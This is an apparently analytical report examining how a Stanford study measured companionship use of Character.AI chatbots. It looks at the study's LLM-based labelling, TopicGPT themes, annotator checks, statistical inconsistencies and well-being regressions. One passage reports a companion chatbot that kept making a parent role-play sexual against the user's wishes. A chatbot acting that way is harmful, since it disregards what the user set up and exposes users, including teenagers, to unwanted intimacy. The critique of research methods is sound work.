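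The researchers didn't need a language model to interpret these answers, which is an advantage. But Ruth's score doesn't reflect her late-night talks about her mother. Zhang and colleagues list the forced choice among the study's limitations. In their later study, *Living with AI Companions*, they asked people at follow-up to rate each purpose separately, because the first round of answers had shown that people often used chatbots for several purposes. Ruth could then have rated entertainment high and companionship moderate.

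### Sorting people's own keywords

Participants also described their relationship with chatbots in a few keywords of their own. The question offered "friend", "system", "partner" and "tool" as examples. Ruth writes "friend, writing tool, fun".

The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of these keywords and told it to sort each into one of four categories: productivity, entertainment, relational or curiosity. Under the prompt's rules, printed in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, "system", "tool" and "assistant" count as productivity. A pet or human-like figure counts as relational even if it is meant metaphorically, as in "my virtual dog". GPT-4o had to skip keywords that only describe what the relationship is not, such as "not a romantic relationship".

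Each keyword gets one label, but a person who gives several keywords can get several labels. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "friend and tool", which counts as both companionship and productivity. The description measure is 1 if at least one keyword is relational, so Ruth scores 1 for "friend", as would someone who wrote only "my fiancé".

"Partner" is probably the hardest keyword to sort. The prompt's worked example puts "reliable partners for learning" under productivity and "reliable partners for support" under relational. Zhang and colleagues also list "romantic partner" as a typical relational keyword and "roleplay partner" as a typical entertainment one. If a participant writes only "partner", GPT-4o has to classify it without any indication of which kind of partner the participant means.

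### Turning chats into a percentage

For the chat measure, the researchers asked their locally run Llama 3-70B for the purpose of each session, including the topic and activity, in no more than two sentences. It had to rely on what the conversation explicitly contained and not guess at the user's intentions. (Two of the four model answers in the prompt are longer than two sentences, so Llama may not have kept strictly to the limit.)

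GPT-4o then received the summary, without the conversation, and chose one main category from the same four. If the summary didn't state a purpose, GPT-4o had to infer the most likely one, although the researchers had told the first model not to guess at intentions. A typical session had about 100 messages, and GPT-4o classified it from a summary of only a couple of sentences.

The last step is to work out the companionship share of each donor's sessions. Ruth has 20:

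| What Ruth did (invented) | Sessions | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the detective story | 12 | Entertainment |
| Tried to make Napoleon admit that he lost at Waterloo | 2 | Curiosity |
| Practised for a job interview | 1 | Productivity |
| Talked about her mother's illness | 2 | Relational |
| Played a smuggler who falls in love with a lighthouse keeper | 3 | Relational or entertainment |

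Ruth counts as a companionship user by her keywords but not by her main use. Her chat measure is 10% if GPT-4o treats the smuggler's romance as entertainment, or 25% if it treats the romance as relational.

Because each session gets only one label, this method can also miss companionship. Suppose Ruth stops in the middle of the detective story and spends 15 messages telling the inspector about her mother. If the other 200 messages are about the case, the summary will probably describe the case, and the session may not be labeled as companionship.

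### Did companionship arise unplanned?

Of the 1,131 participants, 11.8% (about 133 people) named companionship as their main use. Classifying participants by keywords gave a figure of 51.0% (about 577 people). Among participants who donated chat logs, 92.9% had at least one companionship session. Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship may arise naturally as people interact with chatbots, even if it isn't their main reason for using them.

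These three percentages are weak evidence for that, though it may well be true of many users. The multiple-choice question measured people's main use, not what they wanted when they signed up. The first preprint and Stanford HAI called this measure a "motive", but the later version refers to primary use, which is a better name. Ruth may have known from the start that she would sometimes want someone to talk to, and still have picked entertainment as her main use.

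The wording of the keyword question probably raised the second figure. Its four examples include two companionship words, "friend" and "partner", and two that count as productivity, "system" and "tool", but none for entertainment. Someone who just enjoys the role-play and wants to finish the survey might settle for "friend" as the closest example. The researchers could have measured this effect by showing half the participants the question without examples.

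The two survey measures also disagree in the other direction, since some people named companionship as their main use but did not describe the relationship in companionship terms. In the first preprint, 51.1% of people overall used companionship terms, as did 46.8% of those who had not named companionship as their main use. These figures imply that about 83% of those who had named it also used such terms, while the remaining 22 or so people did not (own calculation). Some of those 22 may have been using chatbots to get better at talking to people, which the relational option also covered, and written something like "practice tool".

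*Living with AI Companions* provides better evidence for the researchers' reading. In that study, 331 people who were still using chatbots answered the keyword question twice, about a year apart. The number who described companionship rose from 173 to 217, or from 52% to 66%. Because the question was the same both times, its examples can't easily explain the increase. However, the 331 exclude people who had quit, and those who grew fonder of their chatbots may have been more likely to keep using them. The number who mentioned several kinds of use also rose, from 153 to 180. Part of the increase in companionship could therefore come from longer or more varied answers, which are more likely to include at least one companionship word.

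The chat figure counts donors with at least one companionship session, a threshold that is easy to meet when donors average about 20 sessions each. If every donor had exactly 20 sessions, and each session had an independent 12.4% chance of a companionship label, 92.9% of donors would have at least one (own calculation). Labelling errors could also inflate the figure. If GPT-4o wrongly gave the companionship label to one session in 20, about 64% of donors with 20 sessions and no companionship at all would still be counted (own calculation). The number of sessions varied widely between donors, so these calculations are only illustrations, but they show why the average share of companionship sessions per donor is more useful than the share of donors with at least one.

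### Two percentages that cannot both be right

To support their reading, Zhang and colleagues also report that 47.8% of users who did not name companionship as their main use had at least one companionship conversation. This figure cannot be a percentage of donors if 92.9% of all donors had at least one.

If 92.9% of the 237 donors had such a session, only about 17 had none. If 47.8% of the donors who named some other main use had one, the other 52.2% must be among those 17. At most 32 donors could then have named some other main use, since 17 divided by 0.522 is 32.6 (own calculation). In an earlier version of the preprint, 12.7% of donors named companionship, which leaves about 207 who named some other main use, far more than 32.

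The 47.8% can't refer to everyone in the survey either, because people who donated no chats had no sessions to label. Even if all 207 of those donors had a companionship session, they would make up only about 21% of the participants who named another main use (own calculation). The figure may be the percentage of these donors' sessions that GPT-4o labelled as companionship, but the sentence is about users, so the unit remains unclear.

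The 92.9% is also slightly off. Of 237 donors, 220 would be 92.8% and 221 would be 93.2%, and no whole number of the first preprint's 244 donors gives 92.9% either (own calculation). Both percentages were in the first preprint and stayed the same after the number of donors and sessions changed. The researchers may have forgotten to update them, or may have left out a few donors whose files had no usable sessions. The 47.8% matters more than the 92.9% because it is the only figure from the chats that directly concerns people who named another main use.

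### Role-play that looks like companionship

Fictional characters such as Ruth's smuggler and lighthouse keeper are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The prompt GPT-4o used to label sessions has no rule about fiction, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that role-play can look like companionship. They did write such a rule for another task, in which Llama looked for personal information in individual messages. Llama had to ignore what users said as a fictional character, unless they were sharing their own real thoughts or experiences through the role-play.

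It would have had difficulty following one anyway, because the summaries often don't distinguish between a user and the role they are playing. One summary in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* first describes the user as interacting with the chatbot "as a romantic partner", then describes both as taking on the roles of boyfriend and girlfriend. The user could be in love or could be writing a romance. Another user wants a wise being's help to overcome timidity, carry on a legacy and play a part in an ongoing conflict. The researchers present this as an example of emotional support, although the user sounds a lot like someone playing a character in a fantasy story.

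On Character.AI, a romance may also start before the user has typed anything. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* found that 63% of 1,468 very popular characters, and 51% of a random sample of 1,000, had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user. Since a session starts with the character's greeting, someone who opens a chat with a crime boss out of boredom may be cast as his fiancée from the first line. Chatbots can also introduce romance against the user's wishes. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user set up a character as a parent, but it kept making the relationship sexual. A summary of that chat could easily mention intimacy that the user never wanted.

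Leaving out all role-play would also be a mistake, because for some users the fiction did much of what a companion does. One Reddit user quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* used role-play to experience being loved and looked after by a partner, which had never happened to them offline. Another replayed situations that had set off mental health episodes, because a chatbot was a safe place to practise. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes users who responded emotionally to being cared for in a scene, and some who had trouble separating memories of chats from those of real events.

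The keywords each donor gave in the survey could help show what a scene means to that user. A donor with ten romantic sessions who describes the chatbots as "boyfriend, comfort" is probably using them differently from one who writes "game, story ideas". Comparing these two kinds of donor would be a fairly easy way to find out how much the role-play problem affects the results.

### How the researchers checked the labels

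Three annotators checked samples of the models' work:

| What they checked | Average agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword labels for 50 descriptions | 92% | 0.87 |
| Session summaries | 97% | 0.95 |
| Session labels | 93% | 0.84 |

Fleiss' kappa is a measure of how often several annotators agree, after allowing for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

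Kappa's allowance for chance agreement matters when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If two annotators each approved 93% of labels at random, they would still agree about 87% of the time. If they actually agreed 98% of the time, kappa would be about 0.85 (own calculation). For the chats, the researchers use kappa to describe how much the annotators agreed with each other. A high value means that the three annotators judged the labels alike, though they could all have made the same mistake.

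The observed agreement of 92% is based on only 50 descriptions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97% (95% interval, own calculation). The methods section doesn't give the number of sessions the annotators checked.

A larger concern is that the annotators checked the models' answers instead of labeling the material independently. For the chats, they judged whether each summary and label accurately captured the session. For the keywords, they reviewed labels that GPT-4o had already assigned and settled their differences by discussion. It is easier to accept a reasonable label than to come up with the same one without seeing it first, especially when a session could fit under two headings.

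Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions can influence the people labelling the same text. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw GPT-4's suggested labels and others saw none. The main comparison used 200 excerpts from discussions about health and vaccines in New York, each labelled by five people. The researchers took the majority's labels as correct and scored GPT-4 against them with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and unnecessary labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the people who had worked without suggestions and 0.79 against those who had seen the suggestions as text.

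The suggestions also made the workers agree with one another more. All five agreed on only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see the suggestions, compared with 28% to 38% when they could. So a high kappa is weaker evidence of reliable labels when the annotators have seen the model's answers. The effect was probably smaller in the Stanford study, because its annotators had only four categories and, for the keywords at least, training in how to use them, while Schroeder's workers had to choose among 20 overlapping themes.

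*Living with AI Companions* reports a better check of the keyword labels. Two annotators independently coded 30 descriptions, and the researchers compared their labels with those from a newer model, GPT-5-mini. On average, the annotators and the model agreed on 95.8% of the individual labels. They agreed on all four categories for 85% of the descriptions. That is still good, and it suggests that a language model can sort short keywords reasonably well. It is weaker evidence that a model can classify long role-plays, where it has to work from a summary.

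Even a blind check would not settle what should count as companionship. If the annotators and GPT-4o all labeled the smuggler's romance "relational", agreement would be 100%, but someone who thinks Ruth was simply writing a love story would still disagree with them.

### How labelling errors change a regression

A label that is right 92% of the time sounds accurate enough to use, but the effect on a regression depends on which 8% are wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 people, half of whom use chatbots for companionship. The companionship users have an average well-being score of 4.5 and the others 5.0. In every row below except the first, a model gives 80 people the wrong label:

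| Labels (invented) | Average for "companionship" | Average for "other" | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 4.50 | 5.00 | −0.50 |
| Wrong for 40 random people in each group | 4.54 | 4.96 | −0.42 |
| Wrong for 80 unhappy people from the other group | 4.36 | 5.29 | −0.92 |
| Wrong for 80 cheerful people from the other group | 4.71 | 4.81 | −0.10 |

Random mistakes mix the two groups, so the apparent gap shrinks a little. The mistakes in the last two rows are systematic, meaning that they follow a pattern. In the third row, the model misclassifies 80 people with an average score of 3.5 as companionship users, perhaps because they write about sad things. In the fourth, it misclassifies 80 contented writers of love stories, whose average is 6.0, as companionship users. The true gap and the accuracy are the same in both rows, but one apparent gap is nine times the other. If there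 were no true gap and both groups averaged 5.0, the mistakes in the third row would create an apparent gap of −0.49 (own calculation).

Both patterns are plausible for the Stanford study. GPT-4o may be more likely to choose "relational" when a summary mentions someone seeking comfort, whether or not the user sees the chatbot as company. A cheerful romance could get the same label. Using 20 sessions per donor reduces the effect of random mistakes, which partly cancel out in a percentage, but it doesn't correct a mistake that GPT-4o repeats every time Ruth returns to the lighthouse.

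*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that such errors can bias results or make real relationships look weaker, even when accuracy and agreement between annotators are high. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, make the same point about labels that are more than 90% accurate. They also analyze the case that applies here, where a yes-or-no label is one of the predictors. Another model might have made different mistakes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that even leading models often disagree, so regression results can depend on which model a researcher chooses.

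To see how often this leads to wrong conclusions, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and compared the conclusions with the correct ones. Labels from models with at least 70 billion parameters, the size of Llama 3-70B, led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Missing a real effect was a more common error than finding a false one. The risk of error was highest for results near the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it was no lower for tasks on which human annotators agreed closely.

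The 31% doesn't estimate the chance that the Stanford study is wrong. Many of the hypotheses behind that figure were about differences in the labelled texts themselves, such as whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing than another's, while the Stanford researchers used labels to predict how people felt. Labelling errors could affect the Stanford results for the keywords and the chats, but they can't explain the link between the primary-use measure and lower well-being, because that measure involves no model labels.

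The usual way to correct for these errors is to have people carefully label a random sample and use their labels to estimate how the model's mistakes distort the regression. For the chats, they would decide how to treat role-play, then read perhaps a few hundred sessions in full without seeing GPT-4o's answers. Baumann and colleagues found that such methods produced fewer false findings but missed more real effects.

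Egami and Shin propose a method that needs no trusted labels. It combines labels from at least three sources, such as different language models, and assumes that their errors are independent given the true label and features of the text. That assumption could fail for Character.AI if every model tends to label love stories as romantic relationships between users and chatbots.

The keywords are much easier. One person spending 30 seconds on each answer could label all 1,131 by hand in about nine and a half hours (own calculation).

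## How emotional support and self-disclosure were found in the chats

The companionship label "relational" can cover both a session in which someone tells a chatbot about a divorce and one in which someone role-plays kissing a vampire. To find out what people talked about, the researchers labelled the donated chats in two further ways. They sorted sessions into themes, one of which was emotional support, and they had a language model pick out messages that contained personal information.

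### How TopicGPT finds themes

GPT-4o chose the companionship labels from four categories the researchers had set in advance. For the themes, the researchers had the model propose the categories as well as assign them, using a method that Pham, Hoyle and colleagues introduced in *TopicGPT* (2023).

A researcher first writes two or three example themes. A language model then reads a sample of documents one after another. It assigns each document to a theme on the list if one fits, and otherwise adds a new theme with a short name and a one-sentence description. Suppose the list starts with "storytelling" and "debate". A chat about a duel between wizards fits "storytelling". The next user can't sleep after a break-up, so the model adds "emotional support". A later user wants cheering up after failing an exam, and the model adds "encouragement", which is nearly the same as "emotional support".

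Next, the program finds pairs of themes with similar meanings, the model merges the near-duplicates, and the program drops themes that came up only a few times. The model then assigns each document one or more themes from the finished list, with a quotation as evidence.

Pham and colleagues at first allowed only one theme per document, because the human labels they compared with the model's labels also had only one. They examined five documents where the two labels disagreed and found that several themes would have been reasonable for each. When they let the model assign more than one theme, it included the human label for three of the five. They therefore recommend allowing several themes per document, so the percentages for all the themes can add up to far more than 100.

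The method matched human categories better than older ones did in their tests. On a scale where 1 is a nearly perfect match, it scored 0.74 for Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.64 for the best older method, and 0.57 for summaries of congressional bills, compared with 0.52. Companion chats may be harder to classify, because an encyclopedia article normally states its subject in the first line, while a love scene on Character.AI could be about love or about the user's loneliness.

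In the Stanford study, GPT-4o proposed and assigned the themes using short summaries that Llama had written of each session, so any quotation it gave as evidence would have been Llama's wording, not the user's. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* includes five prompts but none for TopicGPT, so readers can't see which example themes the researchers started with or how rare a theme had to be before they dropped it. The researchers also write that they used "a subset" of the donated chats, but they don't give its size.

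The cut-off for rare themes can affect which topics appear in the final list. When Pham and colleagues refined their list for the congressional bills, they removed "Culture", which applied to only 23 of 32,661 bills. None of the final themes in the Stanford study is about practical help, although 13.5% of donors named productivity as their main reason for using chatbots. Perhaps there were too few of those sessions to meet the cut-off, or perhaps GPT-4o put them under debates and analysis, which also covers problem-solving.

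### The six themes

The sessions ended up under six themes:

| Theme | What it covers | An example from the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional and social support | Seeking comfort, advice or company | A user discusses depression and relationship problems with a chatbot therapist |
| Storytelling and character role-play | Inventing characters and acting out stories | A user demonstrates magic, including fireballs and raising the dead |
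| Romantic and intimate role-play | Flirting, relationships, dominance and submission | A user asks a romantic partner for comfort about their insecurities |
| Risky and dark role-play | Taboo, violent or illegal scenarios | A romance in a nudist society ends in murder |
| Debates and strategic analysis | Arguments, problem-solving, hypothetical match-ups | A user argues about trans girls in female sports |
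| Philosophical and moral inquiry | Values, mortality, the meaning of life | A user tests a chatbot with life-and-death dilemmas |

The support theme includes sharing everyday experiences and asking for health advice, as long as the user is seeking reassurance or connection. It covers people who can't face getting out of bed as well as people who like to tell a chatbot about their lunch.

Emotional support also overlaps with romance. In the romantic example above, the user wants "comfort, reassurance, and validation" from the partner, which also fits the definition of support. The other two romantic examples are mostly physical, with cuddling and kissing in one and dominance and submission in the other. A session like the first example would probably get both themes, while sessions like the other two would probably get only the romantic one.

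The themes don't reliably separate fiction from real life, either. The timid user who was probably playing a fantasy character appears under support, and the apparently first-hand conversation about making methamphetamine is under dark role-play. The methamphetamine conversation may also be fiction, since its talk of "high-purity meth" sounds a lot like the television series *Breaking Bad*.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that TopicGPT treated each session in isolation. If a user joked with a chatbot for three months before telling it about a bereavement, the jokes and the bereavement would be in separate documents, and the analysis would not capture how trust grew over that time. The researchers added paraphrased excerpts from the chats to give readers more of this context.

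### The intrusion tests

The researchers used an intrusion test to check whether the sessions under each theme belonged together. They credit the method to *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) by Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, a study of how people interpret topics that a computer has found. For each theme, the researchers took five random summaries and added a sixth from another theme, which annotators had to identify. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

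The researchers ran the same test on two other sets of themes they had made with TopicGPT. One came from survey answers about how chatbots had helped or harmed people, and the other from messages containing personal information.

| Material | Intruder found | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 93.3% | 0.83 |
| Survey answers about benefits and harms | 96.7% | 0.92 |
| Messages with high or low disclosure | 97.6% | 0.94 |

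These are good results, though the supplement doesn't give the number of sets the annotators sorted. A score of 93.3% could mean as few as 14 correct answers out of 15 (own calculation).

However, the test only measures coherence, meaning how well the summaries under a theme go together. If five summaries described a nervous young hero asking a wizard for courage and a sixth described someone arguing about taxes, every annotator would pick out the tax argument. The theme would pass with 100%, even if GPT-4o had called it "emotional support" and none of the five users wanted support for themselves. The annotators also saw only the summaries, so they couldn't tell if Llama had misread a chat.

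One theme from the survey answers groups similar answers under the wrong description. The supplement defines "Social Isolation" as excessive dependence on chatbots "particularly in a work context", which is also the definition of the theme "Overreliance on Chatbot". But the answers listed under "Social Isolation" are about losing friends and feeling lonely. Because these answers fit together, an intrusion test wouldn't reveal the mistake. One of them also appears, word for word, under "Social Disconnection", a theme so similar that the merging step should probably have combined the two.

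Alexander Hoyle, who worked on TopicGPT, later helped design a more demanding test. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues argue in *ProxAnn* (2025) that coherent topics aren't enough to show that a model's output is valid, because the model also has to assign the right documents to them. In their procedure, people read some examples from a group and name it themselves. They then read more documents, including some that the model classifies as typical of the group and at least one that it classifies as unrelated, and rate how well each fits from 1 to 5.

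Hoyle and colleagues found that annotators agreed much less about congressional bills than about Wikipedia topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings scored 0.71 for the best model's Wikipedia topics, but only 0.31 to 0.37 for the bills, depending on the model. For the Stanford chats, annotators would read a mixture of sessions and rate whether each user was seeking emotional support, and they would soon have to decide how to treat the young hero and the wizard.

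### Is it 80.3% of sessions or of donors?

The most widely quoted result from the chats is that 80.3% of sessions involved emotional and social support. The figure is almost certainly a percentage of donors. The first preprint gave all six themes to two decimal places, and each percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 244 donors it covered:

| Theme | Share in the first preprint | Donors out of 244 (own calculation) |
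|---|---|---|
| Emotional and social support | 80.33% | 196 |
| Storytelling and character role-play | 77.87% | 190 |
| Romantic and intimate role-play | 68.03% | 166 |
| Risky and dark role-play | 30.74% | 75 |
| Debates and strategic analysis | 24.59% | 60 |
| Philosophical and moral inquiry | 22.95% | 56 |

A random percentage with two decimals has about a 1 in 41 chance of matching a whole number of the 244 donors. The chance that six unrelated percentages would all match is about one in five billion (own calculation). Two of the six reported percentages, 77.87% and 22.95%, can't be shares of the 4,363 sessions in the first preprint, because no whole number of sessions gives either one (own calculation).

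So 196 donors probably had at least one session with the support theme. Alternatively, the "subset" of chats could have been exactly 244 sessions, perhaps one from each donor, and the percentages would then be shares of sessions in that sample only. This seems less likely because the six counts add up to 743, so each session would have needed about three themes on average (own calculation). A donor could easily have three themes across 18 sessions, but it is harder to fit three into one session's summary of a couple of sentences.

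The intrusion test also fits better with reading the 80.3% as a share of donors rather than sessions. If 80.3% of sessions had the support theme, at least 71% of the romantic sessions would have had it too (own calculation). A romantic summary placed among five support summaries would then usually be about support as well, so annotators would have struggled to pick it out. But they were right 93.3% of the time across the themes. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because the researchers may have chosen only intruders that lacked the theme being tested.

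The final version covers 237 donors but keeps three of the old figures, 80.3%, 68.0% and 30.7%, and still describes them as shares of sessions. None of the three matches a whole number of donors out of 237. For 80.3%, the closest are 190 donors (80.2%) and 191 donors (80.6%) (own calculation). The researchers seem to have updated other numbers. Zhang and colleagues report 80.13% and 78.85% for people who mainly used chatbots for entertainment, which match 125 and 123 out of 156 people. A group of 156 would be 65.8% of the 237 donors, the same as the share who named entertainment as their main reason (own calculation).

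The results differ greatly depending on whether support is counted by session or by donor. Ruth, the invented donor with the detective story, talked about her mother's illness in two of her 20 sessions. She sought support in only 10% of her sessions, but a count by donor puts her in the same group as someone who sought it every night for a year.

Although 196 of the 244 donors (80.3%) had at least one support session, the share of all sessions that involved support could be anywhere from 4.5% to 98.9%. It would be 4.5% if each of those 196 donors had only one support session among the 4,363 sessions, and 98.9% if the other 48 donors contributed one session each and all the remaining sessions involved support. If every donor had 18 sessions, a chance of about 9% per session would be enough to produce the 80.3% (own calculations, which assume that the researchers assigned themes to every session).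 The true share is probably higher than 9%, because some people seek support much more often than others, but it could still be well below half. The researchers have the labels and could easily publish this share.

Press reports repeated the figure as a share of sessions. According to Stanford University, more than 80% of the donated sessions "revolved around" seeking emotional and social support. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) said more than 80% of the transcripts were "based around" it. Both phrases also imply that support was the main subject of each conversation, but TopicGPT may have assigned it alongside two or three other themes. PhillyVoice also said the researchers analysed conversations from more than 1,000 users, but only 237 people donated any.

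The journalists took the unit from the study itself, so they are hardly to blame for it. It would be safer to say that about four in five donors had at least one conversation in which GPT-4o identified a request for emotional or social support. That is still striking, because most donors said they used the service for entertainment.

### Personal information in single messages

The second set of labels applies to individual messages. Llama 3-70B read each conversation and listed the user's messages that contained personal information, along with the kind of information and whether the level of disclosure was high or low. Messages it didn't list count as "none".

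The researchers took the three levels from Balani and De Choudhury (2015), in *Detecting and Characterizing Mental Health Related Self-Disclosure in Social Media*. That study used them to classify Reddit posts from mental health forums, and its program got 78% of posts right. People who post on such a forum are usually writing about themselves. On Character.AI they may be writing as a pirate, so the Stanford prompt needed additional rules. Here is how it would probably apply to some invented messages:

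| Message | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm 24 and I live in Ohio." | High | Gives age and location |
| "I've never told anyone, but I still sleep with the light on." | High | Makes the user vulnerable |
| "I do most of my writing at night." | Low | Mentions a habit, nothing sensitive |
| "I am so tired." | None | A passing state |
| "Have you ever been lonely?" | None | Asks about the chatbot |
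| "The sea took my brother, and I will have revenge." (as a smuggler) | None | Describes a character's experience |
| "Can we pause the story? My own brother died in March." | High | Shares a real experience during role-play |

The high disclosure category includes ordinary personal details as well as painful ones, so a user who states their age gets the same level as one who describes a sexual assault. Grouping them makes some sense for privacy, since both messages could help identify or embarrass someone, but less sense for measuring emotional closeness.

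The boundary between "low" and "none" is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues define "none" as messages that don't mention the user, but the prompt excludes many messages that do, including "I am so tired". The prompt lists preferences as low disclosure, yet gives "I like pizza" as an example of what to leave out. Llama may have treated similar remarks differently in different chats.

Leaving out passing moods keeps minor complaints from counting as self-disclosure, but it may also hide some distress. A depressed user who writes "I am so tired" every evening for a month has revealed quite a lot, even though each message looks like a passing mood on its own.

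Only the disclosure prompt has a rule about role-play, so the same scene can count toward companionship but not disclosure. Suppose Ruth's smuggler tells the lighthouse keeper that nobody has ever loved him. Llama should not count this as disclosure, because it is a character's experience. GPT-4o can still label the whole session as companionship, and can also put it under emotional support.

The researchers could have used this difference to estimate how much role-play ended up in the chat measure, by comparing the two sets of labels. A companionship session with no personal disclosure is more likely to be fiction than one in which the user talks about their own life. The estimate would be rough, because a real friendship with a chatbot can also consist of small talk.

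Three annotators agreed with Llama's levels 92% of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. This is encouraging, but the methods section doesn't report how many messages they checked or whether these included messages that Llama had left out. If the annotators saw only the listed messages, they could catch cases where Llama had treated a fictional character as a real person, but not real disclosures that it had missed.

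Even a careful annotator would find some messages impossible to classify. For example, "I have never felt this way about anyone" could be a line from a romance, a sincere declaration to a chatbot, or both.

### What people disclosed

The researchers then used TopicGPT to find topics within each level of disclosure. Among conversations with high disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 41.4% a desire for romantic connection and 31.5% current life challenges. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18.0% and substance use in 17.5%. Conversations with low disclosure had milder topics, such as philosophical perspectives (26.2%) and learning limitations like being bad at mathematics (12.9%).

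The 18.0% is the share of high-disclosure conversations that involved suicidal thoughts, not the share of all conversations or of donors. The researchers don't report how many conversations were high-disclosure. If a tenth of the 4,664 sessions were, 18.0% would be about 84 sessions. If half were, it would be about 420 (own calculation). Either number would be a serious matter for the company that runs the chatbots, but suicidal thoughts would be five times as common across the sessions in the second case.

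It is a little unclear here too what the percentages count. Zhang and colleagues write about conversations, while the supplement describes grouping messages. The session-theme figures seem to be shares of all donors, but these can't be, because no whole number out of 244 gives 60.8% and none out of 237 gives 31.5% (own calculation).

Four topics appear at both high and low levels of self-disclosure: life challenges, work stress, and the desires for friendship and for romance. The level depends on the content. Under life challenges, the high-disclosure examples in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* include bereavement and physical abuse, while the low-disclosure ones include trouble at school and adjusting to a new place. The split isn't always so clear, since one low-disclosure example, "emotional overwhelm, need for time and space", could easily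 have been classed as high.

Some role-play may also have been counted as self-disclosure. A low-disclosure example under philosophical perspectives reads "attitude towards victory and defeat, values on life and death", which seems more likely to describe a fictional warrior than most Character.AI users. A high-disclosure example for romance, "willingness to commit", could also describe a fictional character. The supplement lists only these short descriptions, not the messages behind them, so readers can't check whether Llama followed its rule.

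The figure for suicidal thoughts depends on the same rule. A user writing a tragic character may type the same sentence as a user in danger. Because the user in danger needs urgent help, it would be better for a safety system to flag too many messages than too few, but flagging too many would inflate an estimate of how many users are suicidal.

### Neither set of labels entered the well-being regressions

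The share of companionship sessions is the only predictor in the published well-being regressions that comes from the content of the chats. The regressions don't include the themes or the disclosure levels of messages. The "self-disclosure" variable in the regression tables is the survey scale of how comfortable people feel confiding in chatbots.

Stanford University's news story says the researchers measured how willing people were to share information on topics "ranging from emotional distress to substance use and suicidal thinking". Those topics come from the donated messages, and the seven statements in the survey scale mention none of them.

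The study therefore doesn't show whether donors who sought emotional support in their chats, or who disclosed more, had lower well-being than other donors. The researchers could test this with the data they have by calculating each donor's share of sessions with the support theme and share of messages with high disclosure, then adding both to the regression for the chats. With 237 donors, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.18 (own calculation, for a simple correlation at the usual significance threshold), but could easily miss a weaker one.

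## How companionship use was related to well-being

To relate companionship use to well-being, Zhang and colleagues ran the same regression three times, once for each measure of companionship use:

well-being = b₀ + b₁ × companionship + b₂ × intensity + b₃ × tenure + b₄ × male + b₅ × non-binary + b₆ × age + b₇ × single + error

Tenure is how long a person has used Character.AI. Male, non-binary and single are each 0 or 1, so a woman in a relationship has 0 for all three. The error is the part of a person's well-being that the other terms don't account for, such as the effect of their health, their job or a bad night's sleep. The most important coefficient here is b₁, the one for companionship.

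The first preprint lists every coefficient, so readers can calculate predicted well-being scores. In the model with the primary-use measure, the intercept was 4.54, each year of age added 0.01 to the predicted score, and being single lowered it by 0.47. A single 25-year-old woman with average intensity would have a predicted score of 4.32 if she mainly used chatbots for fun. Her score would be 0.47 lower, at 3.85, if her main reason was companionship. Both scores are this report's own calculations and ignore tenure, which made almost no difference.

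### The three results

The final version of the study gives these results:

| | Primary-use measure | Description measure | Chat measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with this measure | 1,131 | 1,131 | 237 |
| Companionship coefficient | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.27 |
| 95% interval | −0.70 to −0.25 | −0.47 to −0.17 | −0.46 to −0.09 |
| Intensity coefficient | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.08 |

All three companionship coefficients are negative, and none of the intervals includes zero.

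The chat model had the same two coefficients, −0.27 and −0.08, in the first preprint, although the final data had seven fewer donors and 301 more sessions. These changes were probably too small to affect the coefficients. But the researchers also kept a few outdated percentages from that preprint, so it would be worth confirming that they reran this model on the final data.

The primary-use coefficient compares people who named companionship with everybody else. About 46% of that second group mainly used chatbots for productivity and 43% for entertainment (own calculation from the figures for donors and non-donors in an earlier version of the preprint). If productivity users are unusually content, perhaps because more of them have jobs, part of the 0.48 would be a difference between productivity and leisure use. There is a hint of this in the donor figures, since donors were mostly entertainment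 users and had lower well-being than non-donors, though they differed in other ways too. Comparing companionship users with entertainment users alone would be more informative, and the researchers have the data to do it.

The researchers also left people's offline networks out of this equation and added them in separate models. People with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, and they would tend to score lower on well-being even if they had never used it.

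### Intensity and well-being

In the two survey models, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being. This link is at least as strong as the one between companionship and well-being. In standard deviations, it is between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on how the researchers scaled the finished intensity score, compared with about 0.12 for companionship (own calculation). News coverage of the study mostly left out the intensity link. A single survey can't show whether chatbots harm or help people, and anyone who takes the companionship coefficient as a sign of harm should, by the same reasoning, take the intensity coefficient as a sign of benefit.

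The positive link between intensity and well-being disappeared in the chat model (coefficient −0.08, p = .43). Zhang and colleagues write that the association did not replicate using chat history data. That model still measured intensity with the survey scale, so the result does not show that the logs contradict the questionnaire. The sample changed from all 1,131 participants to the 237 who donated chat logs.

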